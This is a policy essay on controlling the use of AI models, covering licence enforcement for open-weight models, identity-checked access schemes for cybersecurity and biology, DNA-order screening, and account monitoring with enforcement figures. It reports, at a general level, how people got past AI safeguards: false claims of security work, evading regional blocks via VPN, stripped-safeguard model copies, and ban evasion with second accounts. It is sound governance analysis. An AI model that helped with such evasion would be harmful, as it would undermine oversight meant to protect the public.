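A person who got the model from another website may never have clicked to accept the licence. Under Meta's licence, using the model counts as acceptance, but courts generally also require clear notice of the terms. Meta could instead sue for copyright infringement, although lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, which come from automated training and not directly from a human author.

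The indemnity may not help Meta even if it finds a user who can pay. Meta's licence lists the sections that continue after termination, and the indemnity section is not among them. Meta could argue that the indemnity still covers conduct before termination, but the user would have grounds to dispute this.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) calls for better ways to check whether users follow acceptable-use clauses. Without them, someone running a model privately has little chance of being caught, and the most likely penalty is an order to delete the model, which is free to download.

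### ChatBIT

The best-known breach of Llama's rules came to light because the six Chinese researchers responsible described it in a June 2024 paper on ChatBIT, a military chatbot. They worked at three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Reuters reported the story that November, in an article that Dawn carried as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024).

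The researchers built ChatBIT by further training a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions, and wrote that they would later explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command. They reported that it outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

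Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state company linked to the PLA, described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper covered its use in policing.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company also played down the harm, calling the role of one outdated model irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or pieces of text, used to train most such models.

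Meta may be right that ChatBIT added little to China's military power, but the licence's ban would have been just as hard to enforce if the model had been more useful. The Reuters article mentions no legal action, and a lawsuit in California would have been unlikely to stop military researchers in China. The article also does not report whether the researchers accepted the licence themselves or got the model from someone who had. A team that kept its work secret would probably not have been found.

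Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US government agencies and their contractors use Llama for defence and national security. The public ban remained, and the Llama 4 policy repeats it. In its FAQ, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to ask about prohibited uses, and says it considers requests case by case. The ban therefore requires military users to get Meta's permission, but the ChatBIT researchers used Llama without it.

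### Licence drift

Many users may break a model's licence without realising it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often licence terms disappear when developers put a model into other software, which they call "license drift". They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face.

They then searched Python code on the code-sharing site GitHub for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". To exclude projects that only mentioned a model in a comment, they checked the code against about 11,000 patterns that show a program running a model. This left 136,375 projects that used 6,999 models.

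The researchers checked for lost restrictions by comparing each project's licence and notice files with the model's licence. Machine-learning licences with use restrictions commonly require an application to include the original terms, even if its own code has a different licence. A project counted as a violation if it used such a model but carried only a permissive licence, which allows almost any use.

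By this test, 35.5% of links between a model and a project (128,568 of 362,424) broke the model's terms. In 85% of these violations, a permissive licence had replaced a machine-learning one. Only 0.4% of projects built on models with machine-learning licences kept a licence of that type.

The result depends heavily on the rule about machine-learning licences. Jewitt and colleagues also applied two older sets of rules, one from an earlier study and one from the European Commission's Licensing Assistant, but neither was designed for such licences.

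| Step | Violations under the new rules | Earlier study's rules | European Commission's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

The older rules omit a duty that many model licences impose, so they probably understate the violation rate. But 35.5% may be too high, because many projects include only a few lines of code that download the model from Hugging Face when the program runs. Llama's licence requires a copy of its terms with any product that "contains" Llama, and a developer could argue that this code doesn't contain it. Excluding the cases in which a permissive licence replaced a machine-learning one lowers the violation rate to about 5%.

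The study is therefore stronger evidence that later developers are not shown the use restrictions than that a third of these links are unlawful. It does not measure forbidden uses. A recipe app that omits the Llama licence may never do anything Meta prohibits, but a programmer who reuses its code could see only the permissive licence and conclude that no uses are prohibited. Jewitt and colleagues calculate that developers could have fixed 86.4% of the violations by choosing a compatible licence, which suggests that carelessness was a common cause.

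Restrictions also disappear when people adapt one model to make another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tended to change from restrictive to permissive as developers built on each other's work. It attributes this to pressures towards openness that outweigh "the specter of legal enforcement". The argument about a few lines of code helps these developers less, because an adapted model usually contains the original weights in altered form.

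### What the licences can do

A licence has more effect on companies with assets, lawyers and a reputation to lose. Meta could easily find a firm with 700 million users, and a court could order the firm to pay substantial damages. An employee who proposes a forbidden use at such a firm may need the legal department's approval. The user threshold protects Meta's business more than it protects the public, but the usage policy binds the same companies.

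Companies that run open-weight models for other people are also easy to find. Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 under a licence that requires a hosting company to sign a separate contract with Amazon if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 months (Cornelißen, 2026, *Amazon Ergo*). The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight data-centre chips, depending on the type, so many users will reach it through a hosting company, which can monitor them and close their accounts.

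Hardware will not always limit use in this way. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that the 816-billion-parameter model runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

Licences can also set norms. A developer who wants to behave responsibly can start from Meta's list of prohibited uses, and anyone who offers Llama to customers has agreed not to "allow others" to use it in those ways. This probably helps careless users most, if they read the policy.

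Finally, a licence can give the developer grounds to ask a website to remove a copy. Amazon forbids users to bypass Ergo's safeguards deliberately, but Cornelißen found versions with the safeguards removed on Hugging Face the day after the release. Taking these versions down would make them harder for casual users to get, but people who had already downloaded them would keep their copies. After the LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, Meta used copyright law to get GitHub to take down a program for downloading them. That case concerned unauthorised distribution rather than a forbidden use, and the weights continued to circulate elsewhere.

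### Licences on the leading models in late 2026

Banning a use in one model's licence does little if an equally good model has no such ban. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* found in 2025 that 12.1% of models had a licence with use restrictions, while 61.5% had a standard open-source licence. The second group included prominent models from Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and IBM and Microsoft in the United States. Many open-source advocates reject use restrictions on principle, and GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* notes that some do not consider Llama open source because of its rules.

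In late 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In Amazon's own comparison (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Ergo by 77.9% to 74.2% on a software engineering test called DeepSWE. Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2, under the permissive MIT licence with one added condition, that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* classes this modified licence as permissive. According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), Moonshot stopped using it when it released Kimi K3 in July, so K2's terms are not a reliable guide to those of its successors.

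Some important American models still carry use restrictions. Ergo's usage policy applies to everyone who runs the model, and requires human oversight, testing and notices to users when it helps make consequential decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. But Cornelißen points out that the licence does not specify which country's law applies or which courts would hear a dispute, which could complicate enforcement abroad.

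Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026 under a new licence with "limited commercial terms", and gave the model additional safety training because of the risks of publishing weights. It has not released the weights of its more advanced model, Muse Wonder. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons. Withholding the weights lets Meta monitor use and cut off people who break its rules, but companies that cannot send their data to an outside provider cannot use the model.

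## Identity and purpose checks for cybersecurity and biology work

A company that keeps its model's weights private can choose who uses the model's most dangerous abilities. In cybersecurity and biology, the company often can't tell from a request alone whether the user means harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or from someone who wants to exploit them.

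Users can say they are authorised testers, but so can attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an intrusion campaign by Chinese state-linked hackers who had falsely claimed to be doing legitimate security work. Anthropic believes that people also pass off dangerous biology requests as ordinary research, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a group that got around the company's geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of its work. Anthropic cut the group off without knowing whether it meant harm.

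A provider that refuses all such requests also turns away people who repair software and develop vaccines. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore set up trusted-access schemes, which give restricted capabilities only to users whose identity or purpose the company has checked.

### Identity, institution and purpose

| What the company checks | Typical evidence | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
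| Identity | Government identity document, live selfie | Whether the person does security or research work |
| Institution | Business registration, company email address, listing in a public register | Whether this employee is acting for the institution |
| Purpose | Description of the work, professional certificates, past reports | What the user will do after approval |

Purpose is the hardest of these to verify because no institution records what people intend. A certificate shows that someone has the skills to test a network, but a criminal needs the same skills. A report on last year's project is evidence that the person did honest work then, but it doesn't show what they intend to do now.

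A provider can check part of a security tester's purpose, because a legitimate tester has permission from the system's owner. The owner is the affected person, like the speaker in voice cloning, and the provider could ask them directly. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists this step among its requirements. Asking owners would be slow for a firm that tests many clients' systems, and some clients would not want an AI company to know about the tests. Biology often has no equivalent of the owner, since a dangerous experiment could harm anyone.

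Checking where a user works helps an AI company judge the purpose of a request. A request to analyse malware is more likely to be legitimate if it comes from a bank's security team than from an anonymous account, and the bank can discipline an employee who misuses the tool. But the AI company is still inferring the user's purpose from their employer.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its scheme in February 2026 and divided it into two tiers in August (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as examining malware and responding to break-ins, and Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as proving that a flaw can be exploited.

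Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and secure their account with a physical security key. They must also pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check of the kind banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations can apply for either tier, and OpenAI may ask them about their security work and what they plan to do with the models. OpenAI reviews the applications itself, and buying its products does not guarantee approval.

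Red unlocks far more than Blue. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as finding a way past a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only through Red, completed 95.0%. These figures understate Blue's usefulness, because it removes filters that also block routine defensive work. But accepting a false claim would do far more damage at Red than at Blue, which justifies asking for more evidence at Red. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval even for Red organisations.

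Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not share or resell their access, break into systems without authorisation, steal passwords or data, or take systems offline. OpenAI can suspend or end an organisation's access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

The scheme still contains declarations. Whoever submits an organisation's form confirms that they have authority to sign and that the answers are accurate. The organisation also guarantees that the answers are true, and gives OpenAI an uncapped indemnity against third-party claims if someone misuses the organisation's access. The applicant then goes through an ID check and a check of basic business information.

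Declarations are more useful here than in an ordinary attestation gate, because OpenAI knows who made them and can hold a registered company to what it declared. But OpenAI tells applicants that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company split it into three tiers. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number, and all applicants must describe their security work.

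| Tier | Who can apply | Further evidence | Work unlocked | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Organisations declare basic security controls | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of testing work, declaration of stricter controls | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Two weeks, but currently longer |
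| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Proof of authority to test critical systems, and an account of what Red Team Access does not allow | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | None |

For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation in its own name. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent work document or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

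Faking compliance with these requirements would take far longer than ticking a box and probably require other people's help, which should deter most opportunists. A patient, well-funded group working for a state might still manage it, and meeting the requirements does not prove what the firm will do.

Anthropic also relies on the applicant's word. An in-house testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but that confirmation comes from the team's own organisation. Organisations also "attest" that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they use. The software can enforce some other conditions. For example, a workspace (a separate area of an organisation's account) stays inactive until the administrator restricts or turns off the long-lived passwords that programs use to reach the model.

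In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, mass destruction of data or devices, and damage to the physical world. It also bans any request with a stated malicious intent, though few attackers will state one. An approved organisation needs separate permission to use the models on its clients' behalf, and can lose its place if it does so without that permission. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

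### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much narrower scheme for its most capable models. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the company would not make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because it could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. Instead, Anthropic gave the model to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

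Anthropic chose these partners because so many people depended on their software, which also made most verification unnecessary. Anthropic already knew who Microsoft was, for example, and that it had a reason to repair Windows. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, so they still did a great deal of useful work under the restriction.

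In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards first. But it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which is too many for a company to select by reputation. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into Specialized Access and opened its lower tiers to other applicants.

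Another way to reach more defenders is to give them the model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that searches a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Customers never give the model instructions, so they can't make false claims to it. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access. Some risk remains because attackers can also use a list of flaws, and the scanner doesn't help testers who need the model to do something it doesn't offer.

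### Access for biology research

OpenAI is stricter about who can apply in biology, where *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. Applicants must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable link to the organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. Their research purpose must be consistent with the organisation's mission.

That last test makes sensible use of institutional evidence, but it is coarse. It could identify a property company that wants help with virology, but could not distinguish between two members of the same university department, one of whom has a harmful project in mind. Approved uses cover most ordinary life-science work, from vaccine development to supervised teaching, if the institution has authorised it.

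Applicants tick boxes on the form to guarantee that their organisation has a way to report misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named person who oversees access. An outsider would have to inspect the organisation's internal arrangements to verify these claims. OpenAI can ask for more documents before or after approval. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end its access on the same terms as in the cybersecurity scheme.

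OpenAI has a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research. OpenAI's *Request access* requires applicants to click "I certify" to confirm that the form is accurate, then pass a government ID check and supply basic business details. A staff member reviews the form. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that only qualified business customers in the United States could use the model at launch.

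Approved users still face some restrictions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* covers selected institutions that already have contracts with the company. For these institutions, the models give more detailed answers on topics with both helpful and harmful uses but still block anything associated with weapons. A user who lies about their purpose therefore gains less than they would if approval removed all the safeguards.

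Anthropic has been slower to open biology work on its leading models. According to The Next Web, it rewrote the rules for its biology filters so that its Fable 5 model could answer more questions, but requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to a weaker model. The company said it would use trusted access to let vetted researchers do more.

### How sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers

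Companies that make DNA to order faced the same problem before AI companies did. Most of their customers are ordinary laboratories, but someone could order genetic material from a dangerous virus. Sellers can compare the ordered sequence with known threats, and they can check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.

For several years, US policy relied on sellers' own declarations to decide which companies could be trusted to screen customers. Under a 2024 framework, researchers with federal life-science funding could buy only from suppliers that followed the screening rules. A seller qualified by attesting that it did so, either on a public website or in a statement to the customer and the funding agency, according to a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Molecular Assemblies, for example, "self-attests" that it complies in its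 *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises the journal Science's account of it. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers, which must verify customers' identities and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

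The policy does not cover buyers without federal funding, although Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes it will lead sellers to screen everyone. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that Congress should close this gap. In June, an *Open Letter* (2026) published by GEN had already called for mandatory screening. Endy says the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that has to make the new system work, may not get enough money to do so.

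Most evidence on how well screening works concerns orders rather than customers. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports that two of four screening programs reliably recognised disguised sequences of concern and that upgrades improved the other two. These results are encouraging, but they do not show whether a seller would recognise a customer with a false affiliation. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90% should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These goals suggest that the industry has not yet reached either level.

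A DNA seller has some advantages over an AI company when checking customers. It sees what the customer will receive, and it can hold a parcel for days while someone checks. AI users expect an answer within seconds, and a harmful project may consist of many questions that look harmless one at a time. AI companies therefore have more reason to investigate customers in advance, but they learn less from a single request about whether the customer told the truth.

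### What the companies have published

OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its cybersecurity scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Project Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations. Anthropic has said that high demand is delaying its Red Team reviews, without giving a figure.

Neither company's programme pages give the number of applicants, the share refused or the number of approved users later caught misusing their access. Without these figures, outsiders cannot estimate the schemes' miss rates or false alarm rates. Even if published, a low refusal rate could mean either that the checks are lax or that dishonest people don't apply.

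Companies have a reason to keep some details secret. Monrad and colleagues want DNA sellers to keep malicious buyers from knowing which sellers might let an order through. But an attacker would learn very little from yearly totals of applications, refusals and withdrawals.

OpenAI has apologised for a technical fault in its verification process that led it to remove access from some individual Blue users. It told them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. Its support page does not give the number of users affected or explain whether the fault had admitted people who should have failed verification.

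### Independent and non-Western researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their most powerful cybersecurity tiers for organisations, though OpenAI makes some exceptions. This excludes independent researchers, who may have no employer to vouch for them. A small firm may do excellent work for years without the certificates that Anthropic recognises. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a biologist complains that the restrictions affect half of their work and asks why individuals with ID and background checks cannot apply.

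The companies can reply that an identity document does not show what an individual is working on, and a lone researcher has no colleagues who might notice misuse. That is a reason to ask individuals for different evidence, such as a reference from a laboratory, but not necessarily to exclude them. Checks could also depend on how dangerous the tool is. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on risk, so researchers would not face the strictest checks for every tool.

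Location can also count against an applicant. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists, among its reasons for refusal, the legal environment where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

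These concerns are reasonable, since an honest company may be unable to refuse its own government. But a hospital in an excluded country still has to defend itself against hackers. In June 2026 a US export-control order briefly went much further, barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Disables Advanced Models Over U.S. Export Controls*, Anthropic shut the models off for every customer. Perhaps it could not tell which customers were foreign nationals. DIGIT reports that the government later lifted the controls.

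### Stolen and lent accounts

An identity check establishes who applied, but someone else may use the account afterwards. The physical keys that OpenAI requires are a good defence against theft because a thief cannot copy the login remotely. However, honest users who lose every key and recovery code may permanently lose their accounts. Anthropic limits how long login credentials last and allows only members of the team named in the application to use its two higher tiers.

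These checks don't prevent an approved user from lending a colleague an unlocked laptop or typing in a friend's questions. OpenAI makes the organisation responsible for everything done with its approved accounts, which gives employers a reason to supervise their staff. Catching the sharing that employers miss depends on monitoring, and Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data for this purpose.

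### The laboratory as gatekeeper

OpenAI prefers objective criteria and automated checks, writing that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In its cybersecurity action plan, it argues against limiting access to a very small number of partners, because attackers will not wait. Anthropic at first took roughly that restrictive approach with Glasswing, saying that nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release.

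Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models have lagged behind closed ones by three to seven months. If that is right, restricting a model gives defenders a few months' head start, and every legitimate defender denied access loses some of it.

Both companies write the criteria, judge the applications and can end access at their own discretion. They also sell the models, so they have a commercial interest in approving large customers, and some applicants may be competitors. A rejected OpenAI applicant has little recourse because support staff cannot overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. Under the new DNA rules, a public agency oversees the standards that sellers must meet, but no equivalent body decides what an AI company must ask before it lets someone use a model that can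 break into computers.

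## Monitoring use after sign-up

A trusted-access scheme can establish who an applicant is, but not what they will do once they have access. Monitoring provides some evidence of what they do. If a user accepts a rule against fraud and then asks for a script to frighten pensioners into buying gift cards, the request is evidence of misuse that a sign-up form could not have provided. Monitoring works only while the model runs on the provider's own computers.

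### From a request to a ban

Software has to do most of the reading because staff could never keep up with the number of conversations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes "classifiers", versions of its Claude model that the company instructs or trains to recognise particular types of violation. Several classifiers can check the same conversation as it happens.

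Anthropic also uses hash matching to detect images of child sexual abuse. The software reduces each uploaded image to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with a database of hashes of known abuse images. A match is strong evidence, but the method misses abuse images that are not yet in the database, so Anthropic has a separate classifier for those.

Providers also look at the whole account because a single request is often ambiguous. A request to write a polite text message from a bank is ordinary, but an account that was opened this morning and has already requested 400 such messages, each naming a different bank, probably belongs to a fraudster.

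Staff can then read the flagged conversations and decide what to do. They might warn the user, restrict some features, suspend the account or ban it. In rare cases they tell the police.

### Why most alerts are false

Most users never break the rules, so even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a service has 1 million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive, and its detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. It would flag 900 abusive accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about one in twelve flagged accounts would be abusive.

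A provider that banned every flagged account would therefore lose eleven innocent users for each abusive one, which is why human review comes next.

| Invented example | Abusive accounts | Innocent accounts | Abusive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Accounts the detector flags | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Accounts reviewers ban if they misjudge 5% | 855 | 500 | 63% |
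| Accounts reviewers ban if they misjudge 1% | 891 | 100 | 90% |

Even if reviewers misjudged only one account in 20, more than a third of the people they banned would be innocent. Reviewing all 10,890 accounts at five minutes each would take about 900 hours. Reviewers would also never see the 100 abusive accounts that the detector missed.

A second signal can do some of this work with less effort. If another detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 810 abusive accounts and 100 innocent ones would trigger both. But detectors that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes, so a crime novelist who triggers one violence classifier will probably trigger another. Signals such as requests per hour are more useful here because they depend little on what the novelist is writing about.

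### What the enforcement figures show

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The table compares this with its totals for the first half (Anthropic, 2025) and second half (Anthropic, 2026) of 2025. The last row covers reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that passes them on to police.

| Anthropic's figures | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
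|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Successful share of appeals | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Child abuse material reported to NCMEC | 613 pieces | 5,005 pieces | 15,079 reports |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Claude may have gained users, Anthropic may have improved its detection, or a few people may have opened thousands of accounts. The totals don't separate these causes. They also include bans for breaking other rules, such as those on where Claude is available, so a ban doesn't always indicate harmful use.

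Anthropic probably banned more than 42,000 accounts by mistake in six months, but far fewer than 1.2 million. The higher figure assumes that the 10.6% of appeals that succeeded were typical of all bans, but people with a good case are more likely to appeal than spammers who can open another account. The number is probably above 42,000 because some people who lose an account unfairly don't appeal.

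Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports to NCMEC, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from the classifier for new images. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the same six months, but no totals for bans or appeals. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, so the difference does not show which company has the worse problem or detects it better. OpenAI also says it may send several reports about the same user or image, so the number of offenders is unknown.

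European figures are no easier to compare. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company records warnings in the same category as suspensions and may count several actions against one piece of content.

The most important missing figure is the amount of misuse that nobody detects. A provider could estimate it by having staff read a random sample of accounts that no detector had flagged. But in the invented example, only about one in 9,900 such accounts is abusive, so staff who read 10,000 would find one on average. The provider could instead plant test accounts that imitate abusers, which is cheaper but covers only the kinds of abuse the testers thought of.

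Detailed case studies don't fill the gap either. AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of malicious users it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to help write malware, while 6.5% had used it to move through networks they had already broken into. These percentages cover only the attackers Anthropic caught, and the ones it missed may work differently.

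### The Russian and Iranian influence accounts

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two covert propaganda campaigns. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian operators appeared to control a supposed research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented identity. The center recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

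The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a fake recording that the group released during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

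The Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' social media comments got little response.

OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the Russian group was breaking the rules from its first login, using a VPN to hide its location. An identity check at sign-up might have stopped the group, but would have revealed little about what it was doing. OpenAI learned that from the group's conversations, in which the operators had ChatGPT help with internal reports on wages, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center. OpenAI concluded from these that the group probably ran the center. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators in another campaign who also exposed themselves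 by asking ChatGPT to polish their work reports.

However, the bans came late. The earliest article OpenAI found under the Iranian group's bylines dates from July 2025, 15 months before the announcement. The campaign therefore had plenty of time to reach readers, although the article's date doesn't show when the group began using ChatGPT or when OpenAI first noticed it. OpenAI rated the impact of the Iranian campaign at 4 out of 6 and the Russian one at 5, while most campaigns it tracks rate 1 or 2.

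Closing an account does not remove articles its owner has already placed, and losing access to ChatGPT may not end such a campaign. OpenAI observed that both campaigns closely resembled complex influence operations from before AI, and that AI had made some of the work easier.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools and human investigators identified an account linked to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young resident of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that these tools and investigators look for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI banned the account, but Van Rootselaar later carried out a mass shooting.

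OpenAI did not tell the police. CGTN (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that employees debated whether to do so after reading conversations that described violent scenarios. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* explains that the company saw no "credible and imminent" plan for serious physical harm, its threshold for a referral.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. She also injured more than two dozen people before killing herself.

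CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the shooter got past the systems meant to stop banned users from opening new accounts. OpenAI discovered her second account only after the police announced her name, and then told the police about it.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February, OpenAI promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who repeatedly break its rules on violence, Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reports. The letter also said that OpenAI had spent several months refining its referral criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Under those criteria, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it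 discovered the account today.

Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had made the changes, and reported that the company had not answered similar questions the day before. The date matters because, if the new criteria were in place before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Solomon later asked for a similar review, in which the company would reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

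Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the company has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games. OpenAI also wanted to keep the chat records sealed. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered their release in early December with most redactions removed. The records should help outsiders judge whether OpenAI's decision in June 2025 was reasonable given what it knew then.

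### When to tell the police

A threshold that requires an imminent plan will miss most people who are months away from acting. Van Rootselaar's attack came nearly eight months after the ban. Yet OpenAI's revised criteria still refer to "an imminent and credible risk", so the change seems to be in how staff interpret those words.

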